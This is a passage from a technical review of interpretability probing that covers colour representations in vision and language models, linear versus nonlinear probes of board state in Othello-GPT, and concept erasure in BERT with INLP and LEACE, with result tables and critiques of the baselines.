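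The last two columns are cluster scores. For the adjusted Rand index, Igali and Shamoi grouped the encoder's vectors with k-means and compared the groups with the samples' main human categories. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping about 0. The silhouette needs no clustering. For each sample it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other samples in the same human category and b the average distance to those in the nearest other category. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated categories and close to 0 if a sample is about as near to its neighbours' category as to its own.

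These scores differed little between encoders, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Both scores reduce each sample to its main category, so a colour that is barely red counts the same as a pure red, and the graded differences that distinguish MAE from the other encoders are lost. They also use little data, because only 50 of the 86 categories are the main category of any sample, and the scores leave out those with fewer than four samples. The silhouettes are low for every encoder, which suggests that none sorts colours into compact groups matching these fine categories.

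It is less certain that MAE's high partial correlation reflects human categories. COLIBRI computes its memberships from hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of a pixel's red, green and blue values. MAE learns by reconstructing pixels, so it may match COLIBRI because both stay close to pixel values in ways that CIELAB distance does not capture. Controlling for distance in red, green and blue as well as CIELAB distance would test this. Akbarinia's results give some reason to doubt that the correlation reflects human categories, since his network for reproducing images was among the worst at them. Igali and Shamoi suggest that reconstruction preserves low-level detail, and they stress that the encoders differ in training data, size and method as well as task.

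The ranking was different for photographs with several colours. Linear probes on the caption-trained encoders predicted the colour of the main object 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the colour of the background. For the MAE encoders, the gap was at most 2 points. Training on captions apparently ties colour more closely to objects.

### Colour in models that have only read text

Language models learn which colour words occur together, and this may be enough to recover part of colour space. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on the 18 most common English colour terms. It correlated the similarities between the models' vectors for these terms with the similarities between the colours in the CIELAB colour space. The best layers reached a rank correlation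 of 0.25 to 0.33, while static fastText vectors reached 0.23. Warm colours such as red and yellow matched better than cool ones.

They also trained linear probes to predict the CIELAB coordinates of 330 colour samples, with a control task that shuffled the coordinates. Selectivity, here the difference in explained variance, was at most 0.78 for the language models, 0.72 for fastText and 0.70 to 0.72 for simple co-occurrence counts. The scores are so similar perhaps because of how the study represented a sample. Its vector was an average of the vectors for the words that 51 people had used to name it, weighted by how many had used each word:

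h = Σ_t p_t e_t

where p_t is the share of people who chose term t and e_t is that term's vector. A linear probe can send each e_t to any point c_t in colour space, as long as the 18 vectors are linearly independent, and it then predicts Σ_t p_t c_t for the sample. Random vectors for the words would do nearly as well, because the information about the sample comes from the people who named it. Shuffling the coordinates breaks this link too, so high selectivity does not reveal the problem. The similarity matrices avoid it, since they compare the words' own vectors.

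Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, studied six newer models, five trained only on text and one also on images. They used colour descriptions such as "dark green" in several languages. Probes classified colours with 96.7% accuracy, but the match between the models' similarity matrices and CIELAB was only 0.0 to 0.2, where 1 is perfect. The match peaked in the early to middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. Matrices for different languages resembled each other more, at 0.15 to 0.7. The layers that best matched CIELAB also tended to give the best probes, but a probe can evidently name colours very well even when the distances between hidden states correspond only weakly to how different the colours look.

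### Where networks and people diverge

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, asked people in an online survey how similar the colours of images were and compared their answers with several vision networks. The images ranged from plain coloured squares to photographs. A ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained to classify images, differed strikingly from people's judgements, even on the simple images. A network trained to transfer artistic styles matched those judgements better. The best predictor was a much simpler model that describes an image with 48 numbers from wavelet filters, which respond to patterns at different scales. It predicted people's answers better than the classification networks did, even when it used the same red, green and blue values.

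A model's mistakes about colour can come from a general preference for certain colours rather than from what it has learned about a particular word. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) reports that models favour certain colours even when the input is a number, an invented word or a random string. Many of their errors on real words reflect these built-in preferences.

Nadler and colleagues' result is probably compatible with the human-like borders in ResNet-18, even though both networks learned from ImageNet, because the two tests use different amounts of the hidden state. Nadler and colleagues compared whole vectors, in which texture and shape count as much as colour, while the probe in the moving-border test can rely on just the part that varies with hue. ResNet-18 could therefore divide hues at stable points in that part, even if the similarity between its whole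 vectors for two coloured images is quite different from a person's judgement of how similar the images are.

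## Board squares in a network that plays Othello

In a board game, the moves so far determine what is on every square, so the correct labels are known, whereas nobody knows in advance where a network's borders between colours should be. Othello discs can also be labelled in two equally systematic ways, by their colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. Researchers have tried both on the same network, and linear probes fail with the colour labels but succeed with the ownership labels.

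### The game and the network

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the discs it traps change colour. A player with no such move must pass. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, and a disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show each disc's current colour.

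Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of squares played so far, such as D3, E3, and it predicts the next one. It is not given the board, the rules or which player made each move. It has eight layers, and each hidden state consists of 512 numbers.

On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. The network could not have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02%.

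### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random network. They concluded that the network's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way".

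The result mattered beyond Othello because many methods for interpreting networks assume that features are directions in the hidden state. In the blog post *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, Nanda (2023) recounts a disagreement about the result. Chris Olah predicted the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from a linear representation of something else. Martin Wattenberg, one of the original paper's authors, thought the nonlinear representation was genuine.

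### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda found the alternative labels by looking at single neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd moves, and when the colours were reversed on even moves. This makes sense if the neuron tracks whether the discs belong to the player to move, because that player alternates between black and white.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. They trained linear probes for these labels on the same network and compared them with probes for the original labels. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

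| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty | Linear, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 34.7 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 34.5 |

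A linear probe did better with the labels "mine" and "yours" than the nonlinear probe had done with colour labels. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and got nearly the same result. Their probes' highest accuracy was 75.8% for colours and 99.5% for "mine" and "yours".

The columns of the table may be offset from each other by one layer. The 90.9% at layer 0 can hardly come from the vectors that enter the network, because Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones in those vectors only 76.8% of the time. The 90.9% is close to the 90.8% that Hazineh and colleagues found after the first layer. An offset would not affect the comparison between the best layers.

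The last column is a poor baseline. On average over a game, 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so a probe that ignores the hidden state and always predicts "empty" is right about 47% of the time. The score of 35% is lower than that, so it probably reflects how Nanda and colleagues trained or tested this probe. Linear probes for colours were right 71% to 73% of the time on the random network of Li and colleagues.

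Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated a more informative baseline. It uses a few facts about each square, such as whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago, but does not work out which discs have changed colour since. A classifier given only these facts was right 80% of the time for colours and 81% for mine and yours. Garg's linear probe for colours scored 74%, below this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of the discs that change colour. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 99%. Measured as

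(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

it covered 92% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. Remembering who played where cannot explain that.

### Why the colours looked nonlinear

Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

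c = m·t

A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Its colour is therefore an XOR-type combination of ownership and turn, like the ones Marks tested in Llama. No weighted sum of m and t can produce it. If the network stores m along some direction, black discs lie at one end of that direction on Black's turns and at the other end on White's.

A nonlinear probe can easily combine the two. If r replaces negative numbers with zero, then

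r(m + t − 1) + r(−m − t − 1)

is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, so two hidden units are enough. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues did something like this. If so, Olah was right, and the last step of the computation took place in the probe.

The linear probe's 75% score includes the empty squares, which are easy to identify. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 47% plus half of the remaining 53%, or about 73%. The linear probe therefore did little better than chance on the discs. Its score matches the 75% baseline for decoding an XOR in Llama only by coincidence.

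Nanda's post also describes linear probes for black and white trained on only the odd moves or only the even ones. Within each set, "black" always means the same as either "mine" or "yours", and the probes were almost perfectly accurate. The two probes learned nearly opposite directions, and each worked fairly well on the other set once Nanda swapped its answers for black and white. In this test of cross-condition generalisation, the mine/yours labels carry over to the other set and the black/white labels reverse. A black/white probe trained on all moves has to fit both directions at once, and they largely cancel out.

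The colour and ownership labels are equally orderly, as the original and rotated bands were on the ring of hues. Both sets divide the same squares into three classes, and both follow from the moves by fixed rules. But a linear probe can decode only the ownership labels, whereas on the ring it could decode both sets. This is good evidence that the hidden states are organised by ownership more than by colour.

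### Changing a disc in the hidden state

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a position and a disc to change, then adjusted the hidden state h in small steps:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

Here L is the nonlinear probe's loss when the correct answer is the new colour, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this at several layers, because later layers would otherwise still receive information about the old board. Nanda and colleagues replaced the procedure with a single addition at each layer:

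h ← h + αv

where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square.

Both teams tested 1,000 positions. If the edited board allows N legal moves, the test takes the network's N highest-ranked moves and adds the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them. These two numbers are always equal, so an average of 0.10 errors means an average of one illegal move per 20 positions.

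| Edit | Errors after changing a disc's colour | Errors after removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient steps, nonlinear black/white probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a direction, linear mine/yours probe | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues also edited the hidden states to represent boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, but it still predicted the moves that would be legal on it, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses information about the squares to choose moves, as Harding's criterion of Use requires.

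### Whose vocabulary is it?

The interventions alone do not show that "mine" and "yours" are the network's own categories and that "black" and "white" are ours, because editing through the black/white probe worked almost as well. Each edit applies to one position, where the turn is fixed, so on Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from yours to mine. In the equation c = m·t, if t is fixed, changing c requires changing m. The nonlinear probe finds the correct direction for each position, but that direction reverses with every turn.

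With the relative labels, one fixed vector works on every turn. A fixed vector for "black" should fail because it would have the wrong effect half the time. Later layers can therefore read ownership directly but would have to compute colour before using it. The rules give the network no reason to compute colour, because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player.

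The network's other components also fit the relative labels. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier moves, often use only every other move. Some use the moves of the player about to play, and others use the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues placed nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers in one of these two groups.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules could predict the activity of many neurons well, including 913 of the 2,048 in layer 5. A typical rule says that one square is empty, the next is yours and the one after that is mine, which makes the empty square a legal move. Switching off the neurons for one such pattern reduced the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of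 cases where a different pattern did. These figures leave out the 12 playable squares closest to the centre, where the effect was less specific. Singh and colleagues described the board to their method as mine, yours and empty, so the rules show that these labels work well, but not that they work better than colours.

Even if colour is the wrong description, "mine" and "yours" need not be the only right one. The opponent has normally made the last move, so "yours" almost always means "the same colour as the disc just placed". Only positions after a pass could distinguish the two. A disc that the opponent has just captured is also always "yours", and a linear probe can decode "just captured" with an F1 score of up to 0.97. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "just captured" direction for a captured disc, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Several overlapping labels can therefore pass both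 a probing test and an intervention test.

Nanda and colleagues themselves warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. A network that computes gravity might have a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since the formula for gravity uses squared distance, the second description might suit the network better, even though people usually think in terms of distance.

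### Chess and other games

If relative labels are useful because one network predicts both players' moves, they should also be useful in other games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a chess network with the same architecture as Othello-GPT. It had learned from the move lists of 16 million human games, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Linear probes could recover the board position from its hidden states.

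They also used sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. One direction was active when the player about to move had a knight on f3. This is useful evidence because nobody had trained the autoencoder to look for ownership. However, the researchers still had to match the directions to board properties they had thought of themselves, and they note that their measures depend on such preconceptions. Finding one direction that depends on whose turn it is also provides weaker evidence than comparing two complete sets of labels, as was done for Othello.

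According to Nanda, Haoxing Du had noticed the same relative pattern in a network that plays Go. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to variants of Othello with different rules. Linear probes could read whether a square was mine, yours or empty in every variant. They also worked on networks that had learned several variants, but less accurately.

### Is there a second copy of the board?

The network might represent the board more than once, in which case editing one representation could leave another intact. To look for a duplicate, Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe for each square on the hidden states after layer 5. These probes were 99.4% accurate. A three-class probe's predictions depend on only two directions, the differences between its rows of weights. For each square, the researchers removed those two directions from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what remained.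 The new probes were 33% accurate, and the researchers concluded that the representation is unique.

The drop is large, but the new score is hard to interpret. If the test counts every square equally, 33% is worse than always answering "empty". The new probe should have done somewhat better than that, since the neighbouring squares and the number of moves so far give some information about whether a square is occupied. The score may give the three classes equal weight, in which case 33% is chance, or something may have gone wrong with the retraining. The result also applies only to linear copies of the board, and another probe might still find the board in a nonlinear form.

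### Structure shared between squares

Separate probes for 64 squares and three labels give 192 directions, with nothing to indicate that D4 is next to D5 or that "mine" means the same thing on both. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each label. It first uses weighted sums to turn the hidden state into a table of numbers B, then computes the score for label c on square s as

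r_sᵀ B f_c

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, the probe was 99% accurate and used 57.5% as many weights as the separate probes. A general method for compressing the 192 directions was 85% accurate with the same number of weights. The directions for different squares therefore have a good deal in common.

The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board, and the number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's hidden states with random codes for the same boards, the same kind of probe still found some of this structure, but the distance between squares explained only 24% of the variation. The structure therefore comes partly from the statistics of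 the game and the design of the probe, and partly from the network.

Edits with this probe reduced errors almost to zero, as did edits with separate directions, so interventions again do not distinguish between two descriptions of the same hidden states. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores squares and labels as separate parts.

### Positions where the moves do not depend on the decoded board

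In some of the layers where the board is easiest to decode, editing it has no effect on the network's predictions. Hazineh and colleagues edited the board in the hidden state, one layer at a time, and checked whether the network's predictions matched the new board. The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probes there were 99.5% accurate. By then, the network has probably already used the board to choose its moves. In a one-layer network, probes decoded the board with about 90% accuracy and at least about 95% of the network's moves were legal, but editing the board had no effect on those moves.

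Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about move 30, the legal moves could often be decoded at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. If the network computed the board and then the moves, the board should be decodable first. For each position, they recorded the first layer at which the linear probes had all 64 squares right, and the first at which the network's output step, applied to that layer, gave exactly the legal moves. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal.

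The network may have more than one way to find legal moves. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But edits after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network does not stop using the board. It may make a first guess with a simple rule and then correct it in later layers. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game, perhaps because the network no longer needs the whole board or because the board has become too hard to compute.

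The training data also matters. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 140,000 championship games, less than 1% as many as in the random set. A nonlinear probe still decoded the board with 90.6% accuracy, but 5.17% of the network's top predictions were illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes later work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that this network sometimes predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Its predictions therefore depend on more than the board.

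Cao and colleagues then tested whether the original network's hidden states also reflect the rules that connect one board to the next. They gave it games with three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, and a move that would be legal only for the opponent. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no human labels, although they used labels to check it. It measures how far the hidden state moves from one turn to the next and compares this with legal games at the same stage. After an illegal move, the steps tended to be shorter. The detector's AUC was about 0.68, where chance is 0.5, and it rose to about 0.75 when they used the directions from a sparse autoencoder. This signal is so far only a correlation. They leave it to later work to push a hidden state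 towards each kind of violation and see how the network's moves change.

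## Grammatical labels erased from BERT

When researchers change a disc in Othello-GPT's hidden state, the rules of the game determine which moves should follow, but no such rules determine what BERT should predict if a hidden state represented a conjunction instead of a noun. Many researchers have therefore erased grammatical labels from language models instead of changing them, and measured how much worse the models predict words. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, removing it from the hidden state should cause errors. This is close to Harding's test for Use.

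### Projecting out a label

Their removal procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe for the label. If the label has two values and the probe's weights are w, the edit is

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

where w·h is the probe's weighted sum. This subtracts the part of h that lies along w. The weighted sum is then zero for every edited hidden state, so the probe can no longer tell the two values apart. For a label with more values, the table of weights W has one row per value, and h′ = (I − W⁺W)h removes the directions of all the rows at once. Here I is the identity matrix and W⁺ the pseudoinverse of W.

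A new probe may still decode the label from other directions. INLP therefore trains another probe on the edited hidden states, projects again, and repeats until a probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

Suppose a network's hidden states have two numbers. The first is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and the second holds something else that later layers need. There are two nouns, at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two verbs, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Elazar and colleagues used a type of linear probe that places its border as far as possible from the nearest examples. Here its weights are (1, 1), which give both nouns a score of 2 and both verbs a score of −2. The projection moves the second noun to

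(3, −1) − (2/2)(1, 1) = (2, −2)

The other noun and the first verb both move to (0, 0), and the second verb moves to (−2, 2). A new probe with weights (1, −1) still classifies three of the four words correctly, so INLP projects again. This second projection moves all four words to (0, 0), which erases the second number as well as the label.

### Six labels and their random controls

Elazar and colleagues erased six labels from BERT's last hidden state, which has 768 numbers, and had BERT predict the word at each position. In the experiment below, the word was visible in the input, and BERT's accuracy was 94% before any edit. Any large edit can damage the predictions, so for comparison they also removed as many random directions as the erasure had removed.

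| Label | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common answer (%) | Word accuracy, label erased (%) | Word accuracy, random directions erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
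| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing either set of part-of-speech tags did much more damage than erasing random directions. Erasing phrase boundaries did no damage, although probes could decode them well. But when BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, erasing them lowered its 57.7% accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

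Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a label's importance (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because with only six labels the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Raw probe accuracy also ignores how easy each label is to guess. If the labels are ranked by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common answer, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy is 0.77. The labels also fall in exactly the same order when ranked by this loss as when ranked by the number of directions removed, which is why Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the importance of different labels. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one clear exception is enough to show that a high probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the label. Lovering and colleagues, cited by Belinkov,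 did find a link between how easily a probe can extract a property, measured by description length, and whether a model's predictions are consistent with that property.

As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for dependency relations, so erasing dependency relations must have removed other information too. This is unsurprising because the erasure left only 30 of the 768 directions.

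When words were hidden from BERT, erasing the 12 tags reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. One would expect these errors from a model that has lost information about parts of speech, and random damage would be less likely to produce them.

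### Properties that the task does not need

A model might carry a label it does not use simply because nothing in training made it discard the label. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on data in which a grammatical property never varied and so could not help them choose an answer. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples in which tense did vary. They then probed both sets of models on separate sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present.

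The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Varied in training (%) | Constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe could not have memorised labels for particular words, because different words carried the property in the training and test data. The automatic rules for selecting sentences agreed with the original probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the training sets were probably not perfectly constant, but that can hardly explain why the scores are almost the same.

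Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors used to start training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to 63.8% where tense had varied and 63.1% where it had not. The two scores were still nearly equal and above chance.

In an artificial version of the task, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Half of the strings also contained a *c* at a random later position. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, although these networks were just as accurate on the task. A network may keep information it does not need, especially if it has spare capacity. Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer may be unneeded information of this kind, although Elazar and colleagues suggest that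 BERT had already used them in earlier layers.

### Correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that INLP can damage a model that does not use the erased label. In the example with two nouns and two verbs, the first number alone separates the two classes perfectly, but the nearest words are only 1 unit from that border. A slanted border that also uses the second number is 1.41 units from every word. This distance is larger because the second number happens to match the label in the two words closest to the first border. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a match is enough to make this type of probe use the irrelevant feature, even if that cannot improve its accuracy.

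The projection then changes the second number from 1 to 0 for one noun and from −1 to −2 for the other. If a later layer uses only the second number, its output may get worse, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the layer had used part of speech. The random control does not reveal the problem, because random directions rarely coincide with the correlated feature.

To test this in trained networks, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so the concept could not help them classify. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The researchers then applied INLP with data in which negation was correlated with contradiction to various degrees. Whenever the two were correlated at all, enough rounds of INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing.

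### Erasing a label with a smaller edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to erase a label without repeated projections. They proved that no linear probe can get a lower average loss than one that gives the same answer every time, if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every value of the label. This holds for cross-entropy and any other convex loss. A probe's average loss on the examples with a given label value is at least as high as it would be if each hidden state were replaced by the average for that value. If those averages are equal, the replacements are all identical and carry no information about the label.

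Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the hidden states. For a label with two values, the formula comes to

h′ = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In the example, the noun average is (2, 0) and the verb average is (−2, 0), so δ is (4, 0). LEACE moves the nouns to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the verbs to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One noun and one verb now share each position, so no probe can tell them apart, and the second number is the same as before for all four words.

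This works so well because the second number is uncorrelated with the label across all four words. If nouns had a higher second number on average, δ would include that difference and LEACE would remove it too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that also preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the main task's label.

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds but left the tags slightly decodable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasing the tags with LEACE had the largest effect at layer 11 of 12, although probes decode parts of speech best at earlier layers. With INLP, the effect peaked at layer 6.

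Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the original six experiments. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in per cent after each edit. Accuracy was 94.1% before any edit. Each random control removes as many directions as the method listed beside it.

| Label erased | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
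|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In their INLP run, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency relations or the 45 tags, so they could not reproduce the original effect for the 45 tags. INLP needed 765 projections for these tags, compared with 585 in the original study. With LEACE, removing any of the three labels did more damage than removing random directions, but the losses were only 7, 23 and 4 points, compared with 87, 82 and 32 originally. Most of the original damage therefore probably had little to do with grammar. The new results come from a single run, but a simpler method that projects out differences between class averages gave the same ranking. BERT seems to use the labels, or something closely correlated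 with them, but much less than the first study suggested.

### Nonlinear traces

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. If half of the nouns score −1 on some direction, half score 1, and all verbs score 0, both averages are 0, but a nonlinear probe can identify every noun. The guarantee also covers only loss, not accuracy. If nouns score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and verbs score −1, −1, −1 and 3, the averages are equal, but a cutoff at 0 classifies six of the eight words correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about ranking, where a linear score can still be informative after the averages are equal.

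Later layers are nonlinear, so they may recover a label that linear probes can no longer detect. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If erasing a label does not harm the model's performance, that is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the label.

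Nonlinear traces may matter less in some tasks. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to erase syntactic features from translation and parsing models. From the effect on their output, it concluded that the models linearly encode most of the syntactic information they use. Probes for word-by-word translation became only slightly less accurate, so the erasure left most other information intact.

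Methods for nonlinear erasure exist, but they have drawbacks. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the label became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the hidden state. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that erasing a concept perfectly may remove other information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a label from every nonlinear probe without also removing other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

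### Hidden states outside the normal range

Erasure can also produce hidden states unlike any that the later layers received in training. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. LLaMA 30B's loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, but did not change when they erased random directions instead. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 it would have had by predicting from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should be able to do at least as well as that baseline, so the erasure probably disrupted Pythia in other ways.

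Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared erasure with edits that replace one value of a label by another. BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". They edited the number of the subject ("boy") and used separately trained probes to check the result. An edit's completeness is how close it brings the probe's answer to the intended one. When erasing a label with two values, the intended answer is 50% for each, and

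C = 1 − 2d

where d is the distance between the probe's answer and an even split. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90%, d is 0.4 and C is 0.2. They call the other score selectivity, but it is unrelated to control tasks. It measures how little the edit changes a probe's answer about the other noun ("keys"):

S = 1 − d′/m

where d′ is the change in that answer and m the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S). The table gives results for BERT's last layer.

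| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, replaces, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes the hidden state to the other side of their decision boundaries. Canby and colleagues think erasure scores so badly because no English sentence corresponds to the hidden state it produces. The noun "boy" has a plural, "boys", but no form without grammatical number. The checking probes were therefore not trained on similar hidden states.

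This explanation also casts some doubt on the completeness score. Suppose that after erasure, the probe answers "90% singular" for every sentence. Its answers would contain no information about the subject's number, but completeness would still be only 0.2. The low scores are better evidence that erased hidden states are abnormal than that the label is still there. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, which makes smaller edits. *MANCE* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by restricting any erasure method to changes that keep the hidden state close to natural ones, and reports more precise edits.

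### Results from newer models

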